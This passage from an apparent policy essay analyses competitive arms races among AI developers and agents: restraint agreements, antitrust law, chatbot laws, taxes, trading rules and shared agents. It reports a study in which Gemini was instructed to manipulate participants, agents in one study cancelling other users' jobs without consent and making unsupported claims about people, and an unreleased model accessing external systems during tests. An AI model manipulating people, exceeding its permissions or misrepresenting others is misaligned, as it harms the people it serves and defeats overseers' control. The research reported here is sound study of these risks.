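Cheating pays once a shop can go unnoticed for 14 months if *δ* is 0.95, but for only 4 months if *δ* is 0.8. The lower *δ* probably fits AI better, because a new model can upset the market within months and companies can't count on profits from a deal that may soon be irrelevant.

Firms that don't sign an agreement are a problem even if every signatory is honest. In the earlier model, each firm chooses 3 units of a trait, but the firms together would do best if each chose 1. Suppose some of ten firms sign an agreement to stop at 1 while the others stay at 3.

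| Firms that stay out | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.50 |
| 4 | −1.28 | 1.17 |
| 5 | −1.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | – | −1.50 |

With up to four outsiders, the signatories still do better than the −1.5 they would get if everyone raced, but with five they do worse. The harder problem is that every firm would rather be an outsider than a signatory, so each has a reason to support the agreement publicly but leave the signing to others.

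Sitaraman (2016), in *Contracting Around Citizens United*, argues that rival political candidates can restrain spending by outside groups through a self-enforcing private contract. In Massachusetts in 2012, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group's advertisement helped one of them, that candidate would pay half the advertisement's cost to a charity chosen by the other. A group that advertised would therefore cost its own candidate money. AI developers could copy this by promising to pay whenever a customer used their models to break an agreed limit.

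### Which AI competitors could make a deal

Only a handful of companies make the strongest general models, so they could negotiate with each other. But shops, campaigns and app makers do much of the tuning, and most of these groups have far too many members to reach a deal. Frank acknowledged in his 2004 lecture that negotiating private solutions is often impractical, and he turned to taxes instead. Even if the leading developers agreed to hold back, shops could still train an open-weight model, as Tannenbaum did with Javo.

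Two candidates in an election are much better placed to agree to hold back, as Weld and Kerry were. They could agree not to use persuasive chatbots, or to make every chatbot disclose its aims. They would need a fine or other penalty that still applied after the vote, because if one candidate cheated in the last week, the other would have no later round in which to retaliate.

A company and a supplier that bargain every month could agree to use the same inexpensive agent. Both would save the cost of upgrades whose effects on price mostly cancel out. But they might miss better deals that a stronger model would have found, and neither could easily check which model the other was using.

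Agreements among companion apps are vulnerable to newcomers. A few large apps could promise to let users say goodbye without interference, but a new app that made no such promise could take some of their users' time.

### Could an auditor tell what a company trained its model to do?

An agreement on how to train AI models would be harder to check than an agreement among hockey players to wear helmets, because a company's rivals can't see how it trained its model. Even an auditor with access to the records might not be able to tell what the training was for. Javo would be an easy case, because Tannenbaum trained it on what led to sales. GPT-4o would be a hard one, because the user ratings that helped make it more flattering were collected to improve its answers, and an auditor of OpenAI might have found no apparent plan to flatter users.

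A promise about training could also fail to limit a model's persuasiveness, because customers can change it with a prompt, as Chen and colleagues found. It therefore makes more sense to test how the finished product behaves.

Some ways of holding attention are easy to test for. De Freitas and colleagues audited how companion apps respond to goodbyes without needing any company's permission, and a rival could repeat the audit every month. But a company that stopped delaying goodbyes could still try to hold people longer in ways that are harder to classify, such as making the companion warmer or improving its memory.

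Testing a model's persuasiveness requires many people. Suppose a model changes the minds of 30% of its listeners and its developer secretly raises this to 35%. An auditor would need about 1,400 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A cap on the length and speed of replies would be much easier to check, and such a cap removed AI's lead over coached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

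In any test, the auditor must be sure they are examining the product customers use, not a special version like the one Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Google DeepMind has published a detailed method for measuring manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion instead gives people evidence they can examine for themselves.

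Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictitious funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to push them in one direction.

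Half of those who talked to Gemini got a version that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear, while the other half got one instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions. In the American policy experiment, for instance, they could donate part of a $3 bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

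In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the more manipulative version was often no better at changing people's minds. On public policy, both versions generally influenced people more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. It reversed more opinions than the other version only on health.

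Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of opinion, while maligning other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

An agreement to avoid manipulative tactics would be easy to monitor, since software can scan the transcripts. It would not stop most of the race over persuasion, because a company could obey it and still have a very persuasive model. But if manipulative tactics make a model only slightly more persuasive, companies lose little by dropping them and have less reason to cheat.

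An agreement to limit persuasive power would be much harder to monitor. Gemini's influence was strongest on investments and weakest on health, and results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to test a model on the subjects and in the countries where people will use it. They checked their AI judge only on policy conversations, and they did not study companionship or romance, where competition for attention may be strongest. The researchers published their testing materials, so rivals can also use the method.

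### Persuasion in the companies' own safety frameworks

A company can also limit a trait without waiting for its rivals. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their treatment of persuasion in opposite directions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, chemical and other weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Under that rule, a model could in principle have been too persuasive to release.

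The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published guidelines for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These limits have some effect, since OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's campaign speeches. But restricting what customers may do doesn't limit how persuasive a model may become.

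Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This threshold is high enough that an assistant that persuades shoppers to buy a more expensive kettle would almost certainly fall below it.

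Google DeepMind (2026) still called the new level "exploratory" in March 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April, keeps harmful manipulation in the chapter on misuse. According to a review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update is an improvement, but the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

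OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was responding to an unreleased model that had accessed external systems during cybersecurity tests. That gives little reason to expect persuasion to return to the list.

Each company made its framework's commitments alone, so neither framework is a restraint agreement. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to drop persuasion from its list. Both frameworks deal with severe harm, and neither treats flattery or engagement as a separate risk category. A company could follow its framework exactly and still compete as hard as it liked over most of the traits that matter to shops and app makers.

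### Why such agreements may be illegal

A joint promise would be harder to abandon than a company's own policy, but it could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts have reason to be suspicious, because competitors who agree not to compete usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products.

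Sabin (2007), in *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races*, asks whether courts should tolerate some agreements that end wasteful races. In one of his examples, a group of racing drivers and track owners in New England required everyone to use the same brand and model of tire, after some drivers had been gaining an edge by spending more on new designs. A tire maker sued, but in 1984 an appeals court upheld the rule, partly because it shifted competition from equipment to driving skill.

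In 1991, the Justice Department sued MIT and the eight Ivy League universities for cooperating on financial aid. The universities said that without cooperation, less money would go to students who needed it. Sabin sees their agreement as a limit on a race for the best students that would otherwise direct aid to those with the highest grades. A trial court ruled against MIT, but an appeals court ordered a new trial. The department then accepted a settlement that allowed most of the cooperation.

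The Supreme Court has been less willing to accept the general argument that competition can be harmful. In 1978 it struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that price competition would lead to inferior work, but the Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. In 1999, however, it refused to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising without a full inquiry into their effects.

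Sabin imagines a professional association that limits how much its members spend on advertising each year. If one member's advertising only provokes the others to match it, the limit saves money without changing anyone's position. He thinks courts would probably judge the limit by the rule of reason and uphold it. A limit on how much shops tune their AI sales assistants looks similar, although shops have a more obvious financial interest than a professional association. An agreement among sellers to make their AI agents concede less would be much riskier, because it would come close to fixing prices.

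Sabin recognises that competitors could use talk of an arms race as a "sham" to cover an ordinary cartel. The simple model shows how hard it could be to tell the difference. In the market where firms choose 3 units of a trait, an agreement to stop at 1 raises each firm's payoff from −1.5 to 0.5. If each unit is worth 2 to customers, their benefit falls from 6 to 2 and the agreement does more harm than good. If each unit instead harms outsiders by 0.75, their loss falls from 2.25 to 0.75 and everyone gains. Each firm gains 2 in both cases and so has an equally strong reason to call the race wasteful, which means a court would have to study the effect on customers.

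Agreements that bring the companies no profit are less suspicious, but companies have less reason to sign them. In the example of two addictive apps, a joint promise to remove the addictive features would nearly double the user's benefit and earn the companies nothing. If a court later found the promise illegal, private plaintiffs could claim three times their losses. Sabin expects this risk to deter companies from making useful agreements when most of the benefit goes to other people.

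Sabin favours some tolerance for such agreements in principle but doubts that American courts are the right place to grant it. Judges aren't specialists, and a restraint that was reasonable when a case began may do harm after the market has changed. Regulators can follow a market more closely. Where the law lets them approve agreements in advance, Sabin suggests exemptions that expire after a set period, so that officials can watch the effects and companies have a reason to behave.

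An agreement about a single harmful trait should be easier to defend than one to slow AI development in general. A general slowdown could delay improvements that customers want, such as greater accuracy, whereas few want an AI companion that makes them feel guilty for leaving. Regulators could say in advance that they don't intend to challenge a narrow agreement, but that wouldn't prevent customers from suing.

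## Laws, taxes and new rules for the contest

Competitors who want to limit themselves jointly need everyone's consent and may break antitrust law. A government can bind every competitor without their consent, and a platform can bind everyone who trades on it. Either can limit how much of a trait an AI system may have, charge for it, or change the contest so that competitors gain less from being ahead.

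The simple model shows how these remedies differ. In the market where a trait earns each firm 1 per unit by itself and 2 per unit of lead over its rivals, each firm builds 3 units and loses 1.5, although they would all do best if each built only 1.

| Remedy | Units each firm builds | Payoff to each firm | Public revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Limit of 1 unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
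| Tax of 2 per unit | 1 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Rule that halves the reward for a lead | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule that removes the reward for a lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone has to measure the trait to enforce a limit or collect a tax on it. A rule about what the contest rewards doesn't require this measurement, but someone must control the contest, as a stock exchange controls how people trade on it.

### Legal limits on manipulation and flattery

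Lawmakers have mostly chosen limits, and mostly to protect children.

| Law | Who it protects | Main limits on how AI may hold or influence people | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's 2025 companion law | All users | Notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
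| California's SB 243 | Mainly known minors | Reminder to take a break every three hours | 1 January 2026 | Private suits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York's 2026 companion law | Minors and users of unverified age | No flattery or emotional appeals | 1 January 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| California's Adam's Law | Children | Time limits, and measures against excessive flattery and discouraging breaks | Mostly 1 July 2027 | $15,000 per affected child |

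The EU ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that invented a deadline to sell someone a slightly worse kettle would almost certainly fall outside the ban, although consumer law might still apply. According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The ban therefore prohibits an extreme form of persuasion but doesn't restrict most of the arms race.

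In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that came closer to regulating engagement itself. Companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and could not make dependence a design goal. An emotional companion would have to offer an easy exit and stop when the user asked to leave. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would break that rule or come close to breaking it.

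The first American laws relied mainly on disclosure. New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* requires notices that a companion isn't human, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that they go to users of every age. An earlier draft of California's SB 243 went further, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), dropped that duty. It requires a reminder every three hours for known minors, which does little to limit competition between apps for users' time.

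Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those provisions for minors. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The full text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*) sets default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours per day. It also turns off push notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Only a parent can change these defaults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

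The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours with one company's chatbots and two more with a rival's. Once a child reaches the limit, that company has no reward for seeking extra minutes that day. Below the limit, it can still gain by increasing a child's use from 40 minutes a day to 60. The limit that helped users in Ichihashi and Kim's model capped their total time on all apps, so a two-hour limit per company is much weaker.

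Enforcement is also uneven. An intentional violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $150 million, which is a serious deterrent if anyone discovers the violation. Independent audits should help uncover violations, but they don't start until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many companion apps, which have the strongest reason to hold users' attention.

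New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is newer than California's law and bans more behaviour outright. It prohibits any output that engages in flattery or sycophancy, whereas California's law covers praise "disproportionate to the context". It also bars outputs that put engagement ahead of a companion's safety guardrails. These prohibitions apply unless the company has checked that the user is an adult. Both states exempt customer service bots that can't discuss other topics, so neither law limits flattery by a shop's AI sales assistant.

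The main objection is that nobody knows exactly what these words cover. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A chatbot that tells a child her essay is good might be flattering her or judging the essay accurately. A cautious company could make its chatbot cold, which would remove a benefit along with the harm. Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing tests, since software can check thousands of replies for praise that doesn't match the quality of the work. A time limit doesn't require judging the replies, but it restricts homework help as much as flattery.

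In May, the Business Council (2026) raised a broader objection, arguing that New York's bill would discourage innovation and that the state should give its existing law, then less than six months old, a chance to work. It also objected to private lawsuits with punitive damages. The final law addresses that last objection by leaving enforcement to the attorney general.

Companies may also try to shape a limit so that it binds their rivals more than themselves. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption is a warning sign when it leaves one competitor free to keep racing. A company's support for a rule, such as OpenAI's support for Adam's Law, isn't suspicious by itself, because a company in a wasteful race should want a limit that binds everyone.

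Age checks may also require adults to give up some privacy to get an unrestricted chatbot. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, and that some general-purpose chatbots probably fall under the law. Asking users to state their age isn't enough. California allows apps to use an age bracket passed on by the phone's operating system, which reveals less than an identity document would.

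Older laws can protect adults too. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Courts can use such laws to punish harm that nobody thought to prohibit in advance, but these cases take years, and in the meantime competitors have little guidance on what they may do.

### What happened after the cigarette advertising ban

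If a limit covers only one way of competing, rivals may move their spending to another. The US ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio, which took effect on 2 January 1971, provided a test of this. The advertising seemed mainly to draw customers from rivals, so the companies stood to save money if they all stopped. In 1969 they had offered to stop advertising on air if Congress protected them from antitrust suits.

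The companies did save money at first. According to the Federal Trade Commission, their spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971. Well over half of the earlier budget had gone to broadcasting, so they saved only part of that money and moved the rest to magazines, billboards and other promotion. By 1975 they were spending about $490 million, roughly the same as in 1970 after inflation, so the ban interrupted the race for only a few years.

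The ban on broadcast cigarette advertisements did less for smokers' health than its supporters hoped. From 1967, broadcasters that carried these advertisements also had to give airtime to messages against smoking, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and consumption rose by about 4% by 1973. Other things also changed in those years, but the episode shows how limiting one side's persuasion can reduce the other side's too. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, people judged claims better after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

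The economist E. Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that competition among cigarette brands had weakened after the advertising ban. A new brand needs advertising more than a famous one does, so established companies can gain from a limit on advertising even if it saves them no money.

Defenders of the ban on televised cigarette ads can reply that it was too narrow. Television was probably the companies' best medium, so pushing them into worse ones should at least have made each dollar less effective. The same reasoning suggests that a limit on AI persuasion should cover the substitutes too. If a law capped the length of an assistant's messages, a shop could send more of them, and if it capped both length and number, the shop could spend more on choosing whom to contact. A limit works best when the rivals' next option is either much less effective or better for the audience.

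### Charging for harm to rivals and outsiders

A tax lets each firm decide how much of a trait to build but charges it for the harm. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such taxes in 1920, and Frank modelled his remedy on the charges some polluters pay.

In the model, suppose a firm pays a tax *τ* for each unit of the trait. One more unit now brings it *a* + *b* and costs it *c*·*x* + *τ*, so it stops at

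*x* = (*a* + *b* − *τ*)/*c*

The extra unit takes *b* from the firm's rivals in total and does harm *h* to outsiders. If the tax equals the sum of these,

*τ* = *b* + *h*

then the firm stops at (*a* − *h*)/*c*, the best amount for everyone together. Nobody has to tell it what that amount is.

In the market with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and no outsiders, the right tax is 2. Each firm cuts back from 3 units to 1, which earns it 0.5 before tax. After paying the 2, it ends up with −1.5, the same as in the race, but the government now has the 2 that the race had destroyed. If the government refunds a flat 2 to every firm, each keeps the 0.5. The refund must not depend on how much of the trait a firm builds, or it would undo the tax.

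In the market with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *h* = 0.75, firms were benefiting while harming outsiders. A tax of 1.75 lowers the trait from 3 units to 1.25 and turns a total loss of 0.75 per firm into a gain of about 0.78.

But when each unit is worth 2 to customers and costs rivals 2, the benefit and the harm cancel, and the right tax is zero. A government that counted only the rivals' loss and taxed each unit at 2 would cut the total from 4.5 to 2.5. Setting the right tax therefore requires estimating how the trait affects customers. That effect is the hardest to measure, and critics of Frank's case for government action have pressed him on it.

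Persuasiveness also has no meter. A tax authority would have to repeat an auditor's test, with its thousands of participants, for every shop's assistant.

A government could instead tax something countable, such as messages. In the earlier Tullock contest, AI cut the cost of a message from 1 to 0.1, and two companies each sent 250 messages to a customer worth 100. A tax of 0.9 per message would bring the cost back to 1 and the number back to 25 each. Each company would still spend 25, but 22.5 of that would be tax. The companies' combined spending on sending messages, excluding tax, and the customer's loss from reading them would each fall from 50 to 5. The companies could respond by putting more into each message, as the cigarette companies moved to other media, but they would have less reason to send hundreds of them.

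Madmon and Tennenholtz also argue, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, that charges and subsidies suit platforms that already bill for each use of a model or each unit of text it processes. When people run open-source agents on their own computers, there is often nobody who can collect the charge.

Advertising revenue is easy to count too. Since 2022 Maryland has taxed revenue from digital advertising shown in the state, at rates from 2.5% to 10%, with the highest rates for the largest companies. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax on revenue from targeted advertising, partly to push companies towards subscriptions.

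Such a tax may not make an app any less addictive. If it takes half of a company's advertising revenue, an extra minute of a user's time is worth half as much, but half is still more than nothing. When addictive features cost nothing to add, as in Ichihashi and Kim's example, the company adds just as many. When a trait is costly to build, a tax at rate *t* on revenue reduces it to

*x* = (1 − *t*)(*a* + *b*)/*c*

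In the market where firms build 3 units and 1 would be best, the tax rate would have to be two-thirds. A tax on profit would change nothing in this model, because it would reduce the trait's costs and gains by the same proportion.

A high enough tax could still make companies switch to subscriptions. That would remove their reason to maximize the time people spend on their apps, but the user in Ichihashi and Kim's example was worse off paying for two apps than using two addictive free ones. A charge on each minute of use beyond some daily amount would address the problem more directly. But lonely people who benefit from long conversations would also pay it, unless the company absorbed it.

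### The race for speed in financial markets

Stock markets provide the best-measured example of a positional arms race that new rules might end. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and spend heavily to be slightly faster than one another.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim traced the problem to a detail of how exchanges work. An exchange normally handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell a share for $100 when public news makes the share worth $101. The firm tries to cancel its offer, and its competitors try to buy before it can. If *N* firms are equally fast, the seller gets there first with probability 1/*N*, so it loses the race with probability

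(*N* − 1)/*N*

With ten equally fast firms, a firm that offers to trade loses the race 90% of the time. To cover these losses, such firms offer everyone slightly worse prices, including pension funds that have no interest in speed. In the model, competition drives fast traders to spend the whole prize on speed, and ordinary investors pay for it.

Budish, Cramton and Shim found evidence of what looked like an arms race for speed among traders. They compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 share index. When the price of one moved, traders could briefly profit from the stale price of the other. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round-trip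 time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Ordinary trading records don't show who lost a race, because the exchange publishes only successful orders. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the failed ones too, from the London Stock Exchange, for 43 trading days in 2015. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they found about one race a minute in each of the 100 largest companies' shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

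Each race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but there were many of them. Extrapolating from one exchange gives an estimate of around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. The races cost investors only about 0.005% of the value of each trade, though eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by about 17%.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second or so. The exchange would treat all orders that arrive between auctions as simultaneous and trade them at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only when news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, or 0.1% of the time. The rest of the time, everyone who had noticed a stale price could bid for the shares offered at it, and the highest bid would win,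 so firms would compete by offering better prices.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas had people trade under both sets of rules. With frequent auctions, traders invested less in speed, picked off fewer stale offers and paid lower trading costs.

Exchanges have more often tried speed bumps, which delay orders slightly. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so that it can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit them. But a speed bump that exempts some orders can give traders a new way to be first. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three thousandths of a second but let some orders skip it. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and their co-authors found that this helped the firms that posted offers on Alpha and made trading worse in the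 market as a whole.

Defenders of fast trading argue that it keeps prices accurate and has helped make trading cheap. That is a good reason to use computers instead of telephones, but a weak one for saving another millionth of a second, since hardly any investor needs prices to adjust that quickly. A more serious difficulty is that exchanges sell the fast connections and data that racers need. An exchange that ended the race would lose income, so a regulator may have to impose the better rule. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every five seconds, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

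Some AI contests have the same structure. If the first freelancer to answer an advertisement tends to get the job, every freelancer has a reason to buy a faster agent. A website could hold all applications for an hour and then show them to the employer together in random order, so that replying in one second would have no advantage over replying in fifty minutes. This would work without measuring the speed of anyone's agent. Such a rule is harder to find for persuasion, because a shopper who prefers one pitch to another isn't following a procedure that someone can rewrite.

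### One agent for several people

A platform can also end some contests by having a single agent act for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with giving each user a separate agent, in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for something limited. The scenarios included researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers sharing the machines that tested their code, and friends arranging a joint order or booking.

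The shared agent did better in every setting. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Code release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

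In the joint orders and bookings, a shared agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents that could not communicate achieved only 7% of the best possible value on the computing budget.

Much of this loss had little to do with rivalry. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the joint orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message already waiting for them. Some behaviour was more combative. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent several times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' joint orders.

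This matters for the choice of remedy, because people can keep their own agents if a small rule fixes the problem. Paliskara and colleagues reran joint orders that Opus 5 agents had got wrong. Trying again without changes met the user's request in 45.5% of cases, while blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages met it in 73.1%. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. Adding a lead agent, told to put the most valuable jobs first, helped with the computing budget.

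In a sale, sharing an agent raises the problem of loyalty, because each side can try to gain by misleading the agent instead of haggling with the other. In the earlier example, the student would pay up to $70 for the bicycle, the neighbour could get $40 for it elsewhere, and delivery costs the neighbour $5 and is worth $20 to the student. An agent that knew all this could immediately suggest $67.50 with delivery, which gives each of them a gain of $22.50. But if the student told the agent that her limit for the bicycle was $50, it would suggest $57.50 with delivery, and her gain would rise to $32.50.

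No procedure fully solves this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value and it isn't certain that a trade would be worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. People also have good reason to worry that a shared agent may favour a seller who is the platform's best customer. A shared agent is easier to defend when its users belong to one organisation, such as a clinic, that wants the best overall result and can check the facts.

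### Mediating the choice of agent

A mediator can let people keep separate agents but influence which ones they choose. Madmon and Tennenholtz model that choice as a game. In their example, two parties to a contract can each use an expensive or a cheap model, and one of them can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens that party's bargaining position. Without intervention, both choose cheap models and the tool is used, for a total payoff of 7.80. If the mediator bans the tool, both still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47.

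But the ban helps only one of them. The party without the tool goes from 3.90 to 4.62, while the one who loses it drops from 3.90 to 3.85. A small payment from the first to the second would make both better off, but without it the tool's owner has a reason to oppose the ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from bargaining between 13 real models, all now old. Restricting both sides to most of Google's Gemini models raised their joint gain by about 11%. But if the platform mistakenly allowed one outdated Gemini model as well, both sides might settle on it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for parties that followed the advice, raised the joint gain by about 30%. The vouchers would cost around 10% of the original joint gain.

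Critics might say that markets correct themselves and that a mediator will often know less than the people it steers. The example of the outdated model partly supports them. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that many interactions need no mediator, and they want tests that show when one would help. A platform is well placed to run these tests because it can try a rule in part of its market and compare the results. But it may prefer the rule that earns it the most commission, so someone outside the platform should also be able to see the results.

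### Equal opponents and a basic agent for everyone

Sports limit some arms races by matching similar opponents, as boxing does with weight classes. Pairing AI agents of similar strength would also remove most of the reward for a better bargaining agent, since when both sides in Anthropic's market upgraded, their gains seemed to nearly cancel out.

A platform could let everyone search the whole market and equalise strength only once two parties have found each other, for example by running both sides of the negotiation on the same model. Buyers could then still reach the sellers who have what they want. The stronger model would keep its advantage in finding good deals, which creates value, but lose most of its advantage in claiming a larger share. Bargaining could still be unequal, because one side could tell its agent to be more patient, and Liang and Xu found that patience affected the split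 more than anything else.

Guaranteeing everyone a basic agent would help people who now have none. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants give mostly to the wealthy. A basic agent could challenge an unfair charge or cancel a forgotten subscription. It wouldn't need to be the best, since even the middling models in Liang and Xu's experiment rarely accepted a loss-making contract.

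The guarantee would be of little use if businesses could refuse to deal with the agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an authorised agent instead. The agent would have to state its purpose and whom it acts for, and the business would have to disclose how it treats agents. The business could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. A website overwhelmed by traffic could slow an agent down, but it couldn't ban agents merely because they compare prices.

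One objection is that a basic agent could intensify the contests it makes fairer. In the earlier message contest, giving the weaker company equally good AI raised its profit but also raised total spending. Whether the benefit justifies the extra spending depends on how much weight one gives to the weaker side. The case for a basic agent seems strong when a consumer is facing a phone company.

Another objection is that millions of identical agents may all do the same thing. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the whole group worse off. Journeys averaged less than 60 minutes for 129 of the 240 human participants, but for none of the agents. People's habits varied, which may have spread them more evenly between the roads.

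Variety can be easy to restore. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to split up among services with limited room. They did this badly when all nine received the same number along with their instructions. Giving each agent a different number improved the result in two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, although the agents chose each service about as often overall as before. A government could get similar variety, and avoid dependence on one supplier, by giving people a voucher for any approved agent.
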